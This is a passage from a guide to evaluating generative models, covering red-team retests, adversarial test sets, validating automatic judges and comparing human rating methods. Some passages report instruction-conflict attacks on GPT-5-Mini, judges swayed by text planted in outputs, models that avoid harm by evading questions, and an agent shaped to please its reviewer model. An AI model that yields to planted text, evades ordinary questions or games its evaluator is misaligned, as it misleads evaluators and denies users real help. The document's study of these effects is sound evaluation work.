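After a fix, the organisers should repeat every attempt that worked before. That alone is a weak test, because a developer can block the known prompts without fixing the underlying fault. Ganguli and colleagues found that one simple safety measure, which had looked effective on a fixed set of prompts, made no clear difference when people could adapt their attempts to the model's answers.

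*IH-Challenge* (2026) reports a retest that allowed such adaptation. Its dataset trains models to follow the right instructions when several conflict. A team of 127 people probed OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini before and after this training, and those who succeeded on a task shared a bounty, usually $510. The team beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%. Adding a monitor that checked the retrained model's outputs lowered the rate to 7.1%. The probers made more attempts per task on the improved versions, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the drop.

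A retest should also include ordinary prompts. In the Anthropic study, the models that were hardest to attack tended to avoid harm by evading questions. If version B refused to draw any house outside Europe, it would produce no demeaning pictures of Cambodian homes, but the publisher couldn't use it.

### Test items written to defeat a model

Some test sets, such as those built on the Dynabench platform, are written to defeat a current model. Using such a set to compare several models is unfair to the one it was written against. Suppose versions A and B each fail on 20% of prompts that ask for a particular number of chimneys, and half of A's failures are also failures for B. If writers keep only the prompts that defeat A, then A scores 0% on the finished set and B scores 50%, although the two are equally good. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be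 Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a milder form of this effect in two real datasets. Items written against stronger models lowered scores in general, but they lowered the targeted model's score more.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that these sets may give rare cases too much weight, and that writers may keep returning to the same few weaknesses. Kiela and colleagues allow several target models at once, which spreads the disadvantage among them. An evaluator can also leave the targeted models out of the ranking. The developer of version A can still use the items as a list of faults to fix, but a model trained on them needs a new set for its next test.

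### Reassurance and proof

In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a show of safety that may not make anyone safer. A company can truthfully announce that experts spent weeks attacking its model without saying what they looked for, how many attempts they made or what they found. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that current efforts focus on technical faults in the model and neglect the wider system around it. Practitioners also understand the task differently. In the interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), those with a background in reinforcement learning treated it as exploration, while those from language processing treated it as classification.

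Even red teamers accept some of this criticism. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current efforts. The Microsoft team tries to imitate real attacks on complete products, which at least answers the complaint about testing models in isolation.

Chouldechova and colleagues, among the strictest critics of attack success rates, still defend red teaming as an "existence proof". One reproducible failure proves that a model can fail in that way, and it may reveal a problem that nobody had thought to measure. The developer can start working on the failure without knowing how often it occurs.

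This defence is convincing for failures that a campaign finds, but it doesn't support claims that a model is safe because a campaign found none. If a teacher shows that version B draws a demeaning picture for "a village in Cambodia", the publisher has enough evidence to delay the release. To find out whether version B does this less often than version A, the publisher needs to test both with the same prompts, number of attempts and labellers.

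## Letting automatic judges do part of the work

Comparing models fairly can take more judgments than people can supply. Judging every pair of 14 image models on 1,948 prompts, for example, takes 177,268 comparisons. Many evaluators therefore give most of the work to an automatic judge, a model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, a study of generated text, Franca and Tong (2026) ran four automatic judges on a schedule of 16,560 matches, while nine people completed 304 comparisons.

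The evaluator still needs people to label a sample, and has to check the automatic judge against those labels before using its other verdicts.

### Checking the judge against people

To check the judge, the evaluator finalizes its instructions using practice items, draws a fresh sample, and has people label it without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) describes a small check of this kind. Its judge decides, by a majority of three votes, whether a predicted editing request matches the user's actual request. A person labelled 100 pairs, half of which the judge had accepted, and agreed with the judge on 93. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does, was 0.86.

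Agreement was 95% when the three votes were unanimous but only 50% on the four pairs with a split vote. Four pairs are too few to prove much, but sending split votes to a person would add almost no work.

Evaluators should still do the check even if other people have used automatic judges successfully. According to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), the accuracy of 32 judges on one benchmark ranged from 54% to 84%. On another benchmark, a small Llama model gave a readable verdict on only 54% of items, so evaluators should also report how many verdicts are missing.

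### A tournament with a machine judge

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, built an automatic tournament for models that edit pictures or combine several pictures into one. It works as follows:

1. The competing models carry out the same instructions, from a set of 6,086.
2. The judge, an open vision–language model called Qwen3-VL-32B, sees an instruction and two models' results. It has to choose one and can't declare a tie.
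3. The judge sees the same two pictures in the opposite order and chooses again.
4. If both choices favour the same picture, its model gets a win. If they conflict, each model gets half a win.
5. Software converts the wins into Elo scores with the Bradley–Terry model.

A judge that always picks the first picture produces only ties under these rules, so its position bias can't help either model. Swapping the order is less effective against random guessing, because two random choices favour the same picture half the time.

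Li and colleagues forbid ties because the judge overused them. In a test that allowed ties, the judge declared one in nearly 40% of the cases where people had a clear preference, and it matched people's choice in only 54.9% of them. Forcing it to choose raised agreement to 83.9%. Replacing each tie with a random guess would have raised agreement only to about 74%, so the judge could detect a difference in many of the pairs it had called ties.

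On a separate set of pairs, chosen to resemble the tournament's tasks, the judge agreed with people only 68.0% of the time. That can still be enough for a good ranking if the errors don't favour either side. Suppose people prefer version B in 70% of comparisons, and the judge matches them 68% of the time whichever version they prefer. B's measured win rate is then

$$0.68\times0.70+0.32\times0.30\approx0.57$$

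B still leads, but its margin over 50% has shrunk from 20 points to 7, and detecting that lead takes nearly eight times as many comparisons. An automatic judge can supply those cheaply, but extra comparisons won't help if its errors favour A.

### Comparisons or single scores

Li and colleagues prefer comparisons because automatic judges, like human raters, have trouble applying a scale consistently. They tested a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, using both comparisons and scale ratings on pairs that people had already judged.

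| Test | Scoring each output separately | Comparing two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, image generation | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| Agreement with people, image editing | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Agreement with people, video | 57.0% | 61.5% |
| Agreement between five repeat runs, image editing (alpha) | 0.58 | 0.71 |

In image editing, the judge gave both pictures the same score in 23.5% of pairs, and Li and colleagues counted these ties as errors. Counting half of them as correct would raise the 58.3% to about 70%, still well below 83.7%. However, one judge with special training did slightly better at image editing with single scores than with comparisons (75.0% against 73.3%).

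In the paper's most striking result, rankings from comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with Arena's ranking, while rankings from single scores had a correlation of only 0.36. This is weaker evidence because the test covered seven models, the two methods used different judges, and some of the single scores came from other papers.

### A word list that beat trained models

Franca and Tong studied diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing from left to right. Researchers usually score these models by generative perplexity. An older language model, typically GPT-2 Large, calculates how predictable the generated text is, and more predictable text gets a lower, better score. If G is the generator, R is the scoring model and L is the length of each text, then

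$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(\frac{H(G)+D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)}{L}\right)$$

H(G) measures how varied the generator's texts are, and the second term measures how far they depart from what the scoring model R would generate. A generator can therefore improve its score by producing less varied texts. The best possible score comes from always producing the single text that has the highest probability under R.

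As a safeguard, researchers often also report the variety of words within each text. Franca and Tong built four untrained generators and showed that this isn't enough. One of them, Periodic-400, cycles through the 400 most common words, word fragments and punctuation marks in a collection of web pages, so every text it produces is the same meaningless list. Its perplexity was 19.6, the second best of the 16 generators, behind CoBit-M, a trained model that scored 19.3. It also had the greatest variety of words within each text.

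The four automatic judges then compared pairs of full texts in both orders. They could answer that one text was better, that both were good or that both were bad. Three of the judges placed all four untrained generators below every trained one, and one of them, Nemotron-3 Ultra, ranked Periodic-400 last. The fourth judge, MiniMax-M3, picked no winner in 93% of matches, nearly always because it rated both texts bad. It ranked a generator of random common words third.

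Nine people checked the judges by comparing the first 35 words of texts from the 12 trained generators and from real web pages. Removing four flagged entries left 300 comparisons. Nemotron's ranking of the 12 generators correlated at 0.67 with the people's ranking, while MiniMax-M3's was almost unrelated to it.

The correlation of 0.67 comes from only 12 generators, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. People also read only the openings, while the judges read whole texts. Ranking the generators by their published perplexities does about as well, with a correlation with people of 0.66. Nemotron's clear advantage is that it rejects nonsense, but the study doesn't show that it ranks trained models better than perplexity does.

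The largest disagreement was over CoBit-M, which Nemotron ranked third and people ranked ninth. CoBit-M's texts also repeated one another heavily, which a judge can't detect when it sees only one text from each generator. Franca and Tong therefore recommend reporting a judge's ranking together with measures of diversity. One such measure calculates how much the word at each position, such as the tenth, varies across all the texts, and it is zero for Periodic-400. The Vendi Score can serve a similar purpose for pictures.

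### What people and models look for in a picture

An automatic judge may agree with people overall but give weight to different qualities. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of generated pictures, both overall and separately on aesthetics, visual glitches, anatomy, composition, style and whether the requested objects were present. Several automatic judges did the same, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

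People's overall verdicts were strongly related to every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, while Claude's were closely related to that attribute. If version A drew an ugly house with all three requested chimneys and version B drew an attractive house with only two, a judge like Claude might prefer A where most people would prefer B.

GPT-4o's verdicts on different attributes were only weakly related to one another, unlike people's. Parthasarathy and colleagues treat this as a weakness in the model's judgment, but it could partly be a strength. Hosking and colleagues found that people's impression of one quality affects their scores for another, so people's verdicts on different attributes may be related partly because of rating errors.

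The study also tested single attributes with specially made pictures. A human evaluator spotted distorted bodies with 78.2% accuracy, while Claude and GPT-4o were 52.0% and 51.6% accurate, close to guessing. The models often labeled running or kicking a ball as anatomically impossible. The human scored 99% on judging whether objects were in the right positions, and GPT-4o scored 75.2%.

Those figures are probably out of date, because the best vision–language models of July 2026 outperformed young adults at spotting generated portraits. Evaluators can still run the same kind of test on a current judge. A company that cares about chimneys should check the judge on pictures with known numbers of chimneys, even if the judge's overall verdicts match people's.

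### Correcting machine verdicts with human labels

Human labels can also correct a judge's results. Suppose an automatic judge compares versions A and B on 10,000 prompts, and B wins 60%. People judge a random 500 of the same comparisons. On those 500, B wins 61% according to the judge and 56% according to people, a gap of −5 points. The corrected win rate is the machine average on all the items plus the average human-minus-machine gap:

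$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-m_j)=0.60-0.05=0.55$$

Here *m* is 1 when the judge prefers B and 0 otherwise, and *h* is the same for people. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. The standard error of the result is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(m)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(h-m)}{n}}$$

With 10,000 machine verdicts, the first part of the uncertainty is tiny, so nearly all of it comes from the second part, which depends on the number of human labels and on how often people and the judge disagree. The table shows the 95% margin of error for this example in percentage points. The weighted version multiplies the judge's verdicts by a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when the verdicts are less informative.

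| Share of the 500 on which people and the judge disagree | Simple correction | Weighted correction | The 500 human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

At 25% disagreement, the simple correction is slightly worse than ignoring the machine. The uncorrected machine result has a margin of only 1 point, but it is centred on the wrong value, 60%.

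Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that a weighted correction is worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If ρ² is 0.4, the 500 labels are worth about 806. Raising the number of machine verdicts from 10,000 to a million would increase that only to 833, so the company would gain more from a better judge or more human labels. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. He also advises at least 30 human labels for each version. That is enough for the method to work properly, but detecting a small difference can take many more.

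People must label a random sample. If they label only the hardest items, the gap between their labels and the judge's will probably be larger than it is for the rest. The half-accepted, half-rejected sample in *Edit Recommendation* would need weights to be used this way. The evaluator also can't measure the gap with labels used to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge will look better on those items than on new ones.

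*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this method with another that estimates how often the judge errs in each direction. Planted errors can be used in a similar way to correct crowd workers' reports of false statements. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the correction to rankings. The corrected figure always estimates what the human labellers would have said, so if they overlook confident falsehoods, it will contain the same mistake.

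### Why high agreement is not enough

Many researchers report that a judge agrees well with people and then use its scores without correction. Arawjo uses synthetic data to show how this can go wrong. In the example, a student adds style rules that make an AI system's feedback plainer and shorter, and a judge gives scores out of 25 to 60 examples of the old and new versions. The judge gives longer text higher scores. It scores the new version 0.08 points lower, which looks like no difference.

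The student then labels 15 examples of each version. The judge's agreement with these labels is high (0.83, where 1 is perfect), so a researcher might well have stopped without correcting its scores. But the corrected estimate puts the new version 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The true advantage in the synthetic data was 1.5 points. The student didn't need to know that length was the problem, because the human labels showed how far the judge's scores differed from people's for each version.

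A judge can also create a difference where none exists. In Arawjo's simulations of biased judges on rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement with people's scores was between 0.80 and 0.90, which most researchers would consider excellent. If a judge copies people's scores exactly but adds a fraction of a point to every output from version B, agreement will be high, and because there is little random noise, the false advantage will easily reach statistical significance.

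The correction is worth making even when a small sample shows perfect agreement, because after 30 matches out of 30, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%.

### Known biases and what to do about them

Arawjo and Li and colleagues list several biases that other researchers have found in automatic judges. The table also includes the reluctance to choose that appeared in both tournaments.

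| Bias | What it can do | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Gives one side extra wins | Run each comparison in both orders |
| Length and confident tone | Rewards padding and confident mistakes | Compare the human–machine gap on long and short outputs |
| Reluctance to choose | Makes good and bad models look alike | Force a choice |
| Preference for its own outputs | Favours the judge's own model, and perhaps related ones | Use an unrelated judge and estimate the gap for each model |
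| Susceptibility to manipulation | Lets text in an output influence the verdict | Plant such text in test items and see whether verdicts change |

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they all make the same errors. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* points out that one benchmark's 44 judges came from only a few underlying models given different instructions, so a large panel may contain few independent judges.

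When a model being evaluated is related to the automatic judge, the evaluator should estimate the gap between human and automatic judgments separately for that model. If the judge overstates the related model's win rate by 8 percentage points and the other models' by 2, subtracting the same number of points from every model still leaves the related one with an unearned 6-point advantage.

### When the judge also trained the contestant

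The problem is harder to avoid when a system was trained on the judge's scores, because it has learned to produce what that judge scores highly. In *Generation Navigator*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that works with an image generator. After each picture, the agent stops, edits the picture or starts again with a new prompt. Its training rewarded high scores from a reviewer model, Doubao-Seed1.5. In use, the system also delivers whichever picture the reviewer scored highest, so those scores are a poor measure of how good the system is.

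Liu and colleagues took several precautions. They measured the agent's results on benchmarks with different evaluators. When they replaced the reviewer with four other models after training, accuracy on a reasoning test stayed between 77% and 80%. They also collected 320 judgments from eight people, who agreed with the original reviewer on about 70% of the pairs where both had a preference.

The stable accuracy is good evidence that the agent does more than please one reviewer. Liu and colleagues also say that it hasn't learned a specific reviewer's preferences, but the test can't establish that. Two of the replacement reviewers belong to the same Seed family as the original, and a third is the model they built the agent from. Changing the reviewer after training also doesn't remove preferences the agent has already learned.

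One of their examples shows such a preference. For the prompt "a photo of a bus above a boat", the first picture showed a bus floating in the air above a small rowboat. The reviewer gave it 3.30 out of 5 and objected that the arrangement was physically impossible. The agent rewrote the prompt so that the bus rested on the boat, which raised the score to 4.82, and then asked for a larger boat, which raised it to 4.85. But the original prompt didn't require a plausible scene, and someone who types it may well want the bus in the air.

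## Choosing a method when methods disagree

A company that rates its models' pictures, compares them in pairs and tests them against photographs may get a different winner from each method. Before trusting any of these results, it needs to know whether they differ by chance or because the methods measure different things.

### Six methods on the same eight texts

Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, compared six methods on the same eight texts. To produce the texts, they gave four language models a paragraph about listening tests, which evaluate audio quality, and asked each model 20 times, "Why are listening tests conducted?" They kept each model's best answer and its worst.

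Twenty people judged the texts, five with each of four quantitative methods. One group rated each text from 1 to 5, and another said yes or no to whether it met each criterion. A third group compared the texts in pairs. The last group used best–worst scaling, in which a person picks the best and worst of several texts (four here). The other two methods were spoken and written comments, which the researchers collected alongside the scores.

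| Model | Direct rating (average out of 5) | Yes-or-no (share of "yes") | Pairwise (wins out of 700) | Best–worst ("best" picks minus "worst" picks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.94 | 77% | 333 | 44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.89 | 53% | 226 | −15 |
| Luminous Base | 2.81 | 51% | 249 | −23 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.72 | 46% | 215 | −6 |

GPT-4 came first every time. The order of the others changed, and Mistral rose from last place to second under best–worst scaling. (The paper's text puts Mistral last under every method, which contradicts its own scores.)

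All four methods ranked GPT-4 first. Four random rankings would agree on the top model only once in 64 times, so GPT-4's lead is probably not luck, but the lead depends on how the researchers combined the texts. The other models' worst answers were gibberish, and one was just the letters A to E, while GPT-4's worst answer was readable. Among the four models' best answers, GPT-4's came last under three methods and third under the other. A company that shows customers whatever the model writes first therefore has good reason to prefer GPT-4, though an editor who picks the best of 20 drafts might not.

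### How much the methods really agreed

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. If C pairs of items are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Across the eight texts, most pairs of methods had a tau above 0.5, which Popp and colleagues call strong.

The gibberish accounts for much of this. Eight texts make 28 pairs, 15 of which contain one readable text and one piece of gibberish. Every method ordered those 15 correctly. If the methods had ordered the other 13 at random, tau would still have averaged 15/28, or 0.54.

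Popp and colleagues also compared the total scores with each text's similarity to a reference answer, and found taus between 0.55 and 0.64. They conclude that all four methods are valid, but the taus are barely above 0.54, and the researchers had used the same similarity score to choose the worst texts. The result shows little more than that people can tell sense from nonsense with any of these methods.

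With four models there are only six pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. Different people used each method, so the changes in order could come from the people rather than the methods. Popp and colleagues accept that five people per method are too few to compare the models properly, and did not repeat any method to see whether its results would hold.

In interviews, 45% of participants said they had trouble deciding whether a text was honest, because honesty seemed to require knowing the writer's intentions. Others couldn't separate readability from fluency. People who interpret a criterion differently will give different answers under any method, and a larger sample would not fix this.

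### Why pairwise testing looked 22 times as expensive

Popp and colleagues estimated what a full comparison of the four models would cost at €12 an hour.

| Method | Minutes per person | People needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Best–worst scaling | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Yes-or-no | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Pairwise | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

Pairwise testing took 2.3 times as long per person as direct rating and was estimated to need 9.3 times as many people. Most of the cost gap comes from the number of people, which the researchers extrapolated from the differences that five people per method happened to produce. If the true differences in ratings were half as large as in that sample, direct rating would need four times as many people (128) and cost €677. With 32 people for each method, pairwise testing would cost €393.

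The design also explains why the pairwise sessions were longer. Comparing every pair of eight texts on ten criteria takes 280 answers, while rating each text takes 80. The comparisons therefore took longer overall, even though each took about 13 seconds and each rating about 20. A company with only two versions would need one comparison instead of two ratings per criterion, so pairwise testing could easily take less time. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, warns that comparing every pair becomes unwieldy with about four or more systems.

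Session times also depend on the design of the rating page. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues repeated the direct rating with five new people and a redesigned page. The evaluation took 16 minutes longer on average, mostly because people wrote more comments. That increase is larger than the 12-minute gap between direct rating and best–worst scaling in the first study.

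### Experts and long research reports

Reading takes far more time when the outputs are long. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested a benchmark for AI systems that write reports answering computer-science research questions. An automatic judge scores each report on whether it covers the expected points, whether its paragraphs are relevant, whether its claims have supporting citations, and whether each citation supports its claim. The overall score is the average of these four scores.

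Five experts ranked reports from six systems in sets of three, with ties allowed. Two experts judged each of 200 sets and agreed on 55.0% of the pairs of reports. Many of the disagreements were between a tie and a narrow preference. Hwang and colleagues say that giving such cases half credit raises agreement to 82.9%, but half credit for all of the remaining 45% would raise it to only 77.5%. They probably gave full credit, which would mean the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

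The automatic judge's overall score matched an expert's preference in 51.6% of pairs, about as often as experts matched each other. The judge's ranking of whole systems correlated with the experts' at 0.40, or 0.60 on the pairs where the experts agreed. For single reports, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.36. Like the translation ratings that Riley and colleagues analysed, the benchmark is better at comparing whole systems than single outputs.

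Leaving out one system, Elicit, raised the correlation for whole systems to 0.70, and to 1.00 where the experts agreed. The researchers had put all the reports into one format, and they suspect that this made Elicit's harder to read. If so, layout caused part of the disagreement. But leaving out a system because the methods disagree about it will improve the correlation whatever the cause, and five systems make only ten pairs.

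Agreement also depends on which systems an evaluator includes. Experts agreed on 73.1% of comparisons between two systems of very different quality, and on 55.3% of those between the two best systems. A method can therefore look more reliable in one study than in another just because the raters had easier choices.

Hwang and colleagues then tested the effect of expertise. Near-experts judged reports on existing questions in their field, while deep experts wrote questions about topics they knew very well. The judge's overall score matched the near-experts' preferences in 65.0% of pairs and the deep experts' in 57.3%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep one. That is plausible, but the two figures come from only 60 and 75 pairs, so the margin of error for the difference is at least 16 points. The questions and one of the systems also differed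 between the two groups.

Each set of three reports took an expert 45 to 50 minutes. At the average pay of $31 an hour, a set would cost $23 to $26, or about $8 per pair. The 400 rankings would have cost roughly $10,000.

The table compares these costs with others. The figure for automatic judges is an approximation from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which also puts the cost of 1,000 human judgments at $1,000 or more.

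| Judgment | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Automatic judge, one verdict | 1 to 5 US cents |
| Person decides whether one picture is real | 2 US cents (2019) |
| Person compares two short texts on one criterion | 4 euro cents |
| Person rates one short text on one criterion | 7 euro cents |
| Person picks the real message after reading 1,300 to 1,700 words | 80 US cents |
| Expert compares two long research reports | $8 |

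The length of the material and the expertise of the judges affect cost much more than the choice between ratings and comparisons. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,050 decisive votes, which would cost about $40 to $50 for short texts and over $8,000 for research reports. The table omits adversarial probing because its cost depends on how long people search.

### Why overall preference can't check one criterion

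The experts also rated the reports on each criterion. The table shows how often the automatic judge's score for a criterion matched the experts' overall preference and how often it matched their rating on that criterion.

| Criterion | Near-experts: preference | Near-experts: same criterion | Deep experts: preference | Deep experts: same criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the expected points | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
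| Paragraphs are relevant | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Claims have support | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Citations support their claims | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

The experts' ratings of coverage show that the judge was much better at checking coverage than the preferences alone would suggest, since those made it look very poor.

A simple model explains the gap. Suppose a reader's preference is the sum of four independent qualities that matter equally. The correlation between the preference and any one quality is then 1/√4, or 0.5. If the differences between reports follow a bell curve, a perfect measure of one quality will pick the reader's preferred report with probability

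$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(0.5)}{\pi}=\frac{2}{3}$$

So even a flawless check of citations would disagree with overall preference a third of the time.

Readers also weigh the qualities differently. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of coverage and relevance, while another cared more about support for claims. These differences average out over many readers and questions, so preferences can rank whole systems. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which collected 119,890 judgments from 23,404 people, likewise argues that a single vote hides several kinds of quality.

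Asking about the criterion made almost no difference in the last row of the table, where the disagreement had a separate cause. The judge had often checked different claims from those the experts chose. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked the same claims as the judge, and agreement on whether a citation supported its claim rose to 75%.

An evaluator who wants to check one criterion should ask about it directly, preferably in a separate task. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of research on evaluating generated text, reports that separate tasks make the scores for different criteria less dependent on one another, but running several tasks costs more. Adding the criteria to the ranking task roughly doubled the time Hwang's experts needed, to 90 minutes per set.

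### No neutral arbiter

When two evaluation methods disagree, evaluators have no better measure of a text's or picture's quality to check both against. Popp and colleagues used similarity to a reference answer as their standard, but that penalises good answers worded differently from the reference. Hwang and colleagues used expert preference, but the experts disagreed with one another.

Each method uses its own definition of quality, so if version A wins one test and version B another, both results may be right.

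When methods disagree, real-world outcomes give better evidence of which one to trust. Popp and colleagues suggest looking at how widely people adopt applications built on each model. But adoption also depends on price, speed and advertising, and a company usually has to choose a version before it has adoption data.

### Repeat each method on itself first

Two methods can't be expected to agree with each other more closely than each agrees with itself when repeated. The company should therefore run both its ratings and its comparisons twice, with different people drawn from the same group. If it can't afford a second run, it can split the raters into two random halves and compare their results.

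Suppose the company calculates, for each of 200 prompts, how far version B beats version A. If the correlation between two runs of ratings is r₁ and between two runs of comparisons is r₂, random error limits the expected correlation between one run of each to

$$r_{\text{max}}=\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

This assumes that the errors in different runs are unrelated. The figures below are invented.

| | Ratings, first run against second | Comparisons, first run against second | Ceiling | Ratings against comparisons |
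|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy methods | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Stable methods | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The correlation between ratings and comparisons is 0.60 in both rows. In the first row, that is nearly the highest value possible given the noise, so the company needs more data before it looks for an explanation. In the second row, the methods differ consistently.

*BenchBrowser* (2026) applies the same logic to sets of test questions. It correlates the model ranking from a full test with the ranking from a small part of that test, and uses the result as the baseline for judging other questions. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) repeated its own benchmark in several ways. Only 79% of single test runs gave the same verdict in all three repeats, but average scores from different repeats correlated at 0.98 or higher. The ranking from new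 tasks had a tau of 0.87 with the original ranking. Someone comparing that benchmark with another method should therefore treat 0.87, not 1, as excellent agreement.

If the methods are stable and still disagree, the company should change one thing at a time. Popp and colleagues kept the criteria largely the same but changed both the format and the people. For the houses, the company could ask four questions of similar people:

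| | One picture at a time | Two pictures together |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | How realistic is this house? | Which house is more realistic? |
| Consistency | How well does it match the prompt? | Which matches the prompt better? |

If the winner changes between rows, the versions have different strengths and the company has to decide which matters more. If it changes between columns, the format is causing the change. One format may bias people, for example toward the left-hand picture. People may also notice flaws when comparing pictures side by side that they miss in a single picture. In that case, the single-picture result is more relevant to customers who will only see one version.

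A method can also give the same wrong result in both runs, so the company should include some pictures with known answers to catch these errors.

### Evaluation as social-science measurement

Wallach and colleagues argue that this kind of investigation is routine in the social sciences and that AI researchers should adopt it. Their framework separates the definition from the instrument, which helps to find the cause of a disagreement. If two instruments use the same definition but give different results, at least one of them is probably at fault. If they use different definitions, the results alone can't show whether the cause is the definition, the instrument or both.

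The framework also includes tests for a single instrument. The instrument's scores should resemble those of other measures of the same thing, differ from those of measures of other things, and predict related events. For example, a score for how demeaning pictures of homes are should predict complaints from people in the countries shown, and should not rise just because a picture is gloomy.

Wallach and colleagues argue that current evaluations, which some people think work well enough, are no longer sufficient because companies use generative models so widely. *Measuring what Matters* found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks it reviewed come with a justification for why they are a valid measure of something important.

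A more serious objection is that evaluators may only need rankings. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that scores on image-recognition tests vary widely between datasets, while the order of the models stays largely the same. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset deliberately different from ImageNet, retrained the main models on it, and got the same ranking. If rankings are that stable, a company could choose the better model without settling what the test measures.

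But the essay explains why this stability doesn't extend to current language models. Some have been trained on material close to the test, and adding a weak model can change rankings that combine many tasks. Also, most of the tasks discussed here, unlike image recognition, don't have right answers.

Some decisions need more than a ranking. In *K-Bench* (2026), three automatic judges scored 1,602 attempts at real scientific requests and put them in nearly the same order (a concordance of 0.955, where 1 means identical). But they disagreed about how good the work was. Two judges scored two of the nine models above 8, while the third scored none that high. A company could use any of the judges to choose the best model, but not to decide whether that model is good enough.

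In *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025) also note that pairwise methods often can't provide the absolute scores that a pass mark requires. They have automatic judges score a single text by comparing it with synthetic texts. An evaluator working with human raters could similarly agree on one barely acceptable picture and ask whether each new picture is better.

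Measurement theorists also disagree about what validity is, as Freiesleben (2026) explains in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. On one account, a test is valid only if the property it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this assumes too much about language models. On another, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular use of the scores. He considers this too broad and too vague about what the test measures. He prefers a third account, in which researchers define a property by its expected relations to other properties and then check whether the scores fit those relations.

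His preference makes sense for a large claim such as "this model can reason". The second account is probably more useful to a company choosing between two versions, because the company already knows how it will use the result.

Borrowing the vocabulary of social science doesn't improve a measurement by itself. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that the approach will help only if researchers apply its formal models to actual results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) attempts this, using AI models' scores on individual questions to examine 56 benchmarks. A small company doesn't need anything so elaborate and can instead define what it is measuring, repeat its method once and include some questions with known answers.

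### From decision to method

The designs in the table are starting points for short texts or single pictures. A pilot may show that a particular study needs more.

| Decision | Method | Evidence needed | Main risk | Cheapest adequate design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace version A with B? | Pairwise preference | A win rate reliably above the level that justifies switching | The preferred version has a fault that voters miss | One vote per prompt from many people, about 1,050 decisive votes to detect a 55% win rate |
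| Which of many models is best? | Pairwise preference | A ranking that survives a repeat and a change of prompts | The automatic judge favours some models | Automatic comparisons, corrected with a few hundred random human votes |
| Is it good enough to release? | Direct rating | The share of outputs above a written pass mark | Raters put the pass mark in different places | Yes-or-no answers, with an agreed borderline example |
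| Does it meet one criterion? | Direct rating | Answers about that criterion alone | General impressions affect the answers | One rater per output, a second rater on a sample, and planted errors |
| Can people tell it from the real thing? | Turing-style test | Accuracy within a range around 50% chosen in advance | Careless judges make the model look realistic | Untimed test with matched real items and a weak model as a check, about 1,080 verdicts for a range of 45% to 55% |
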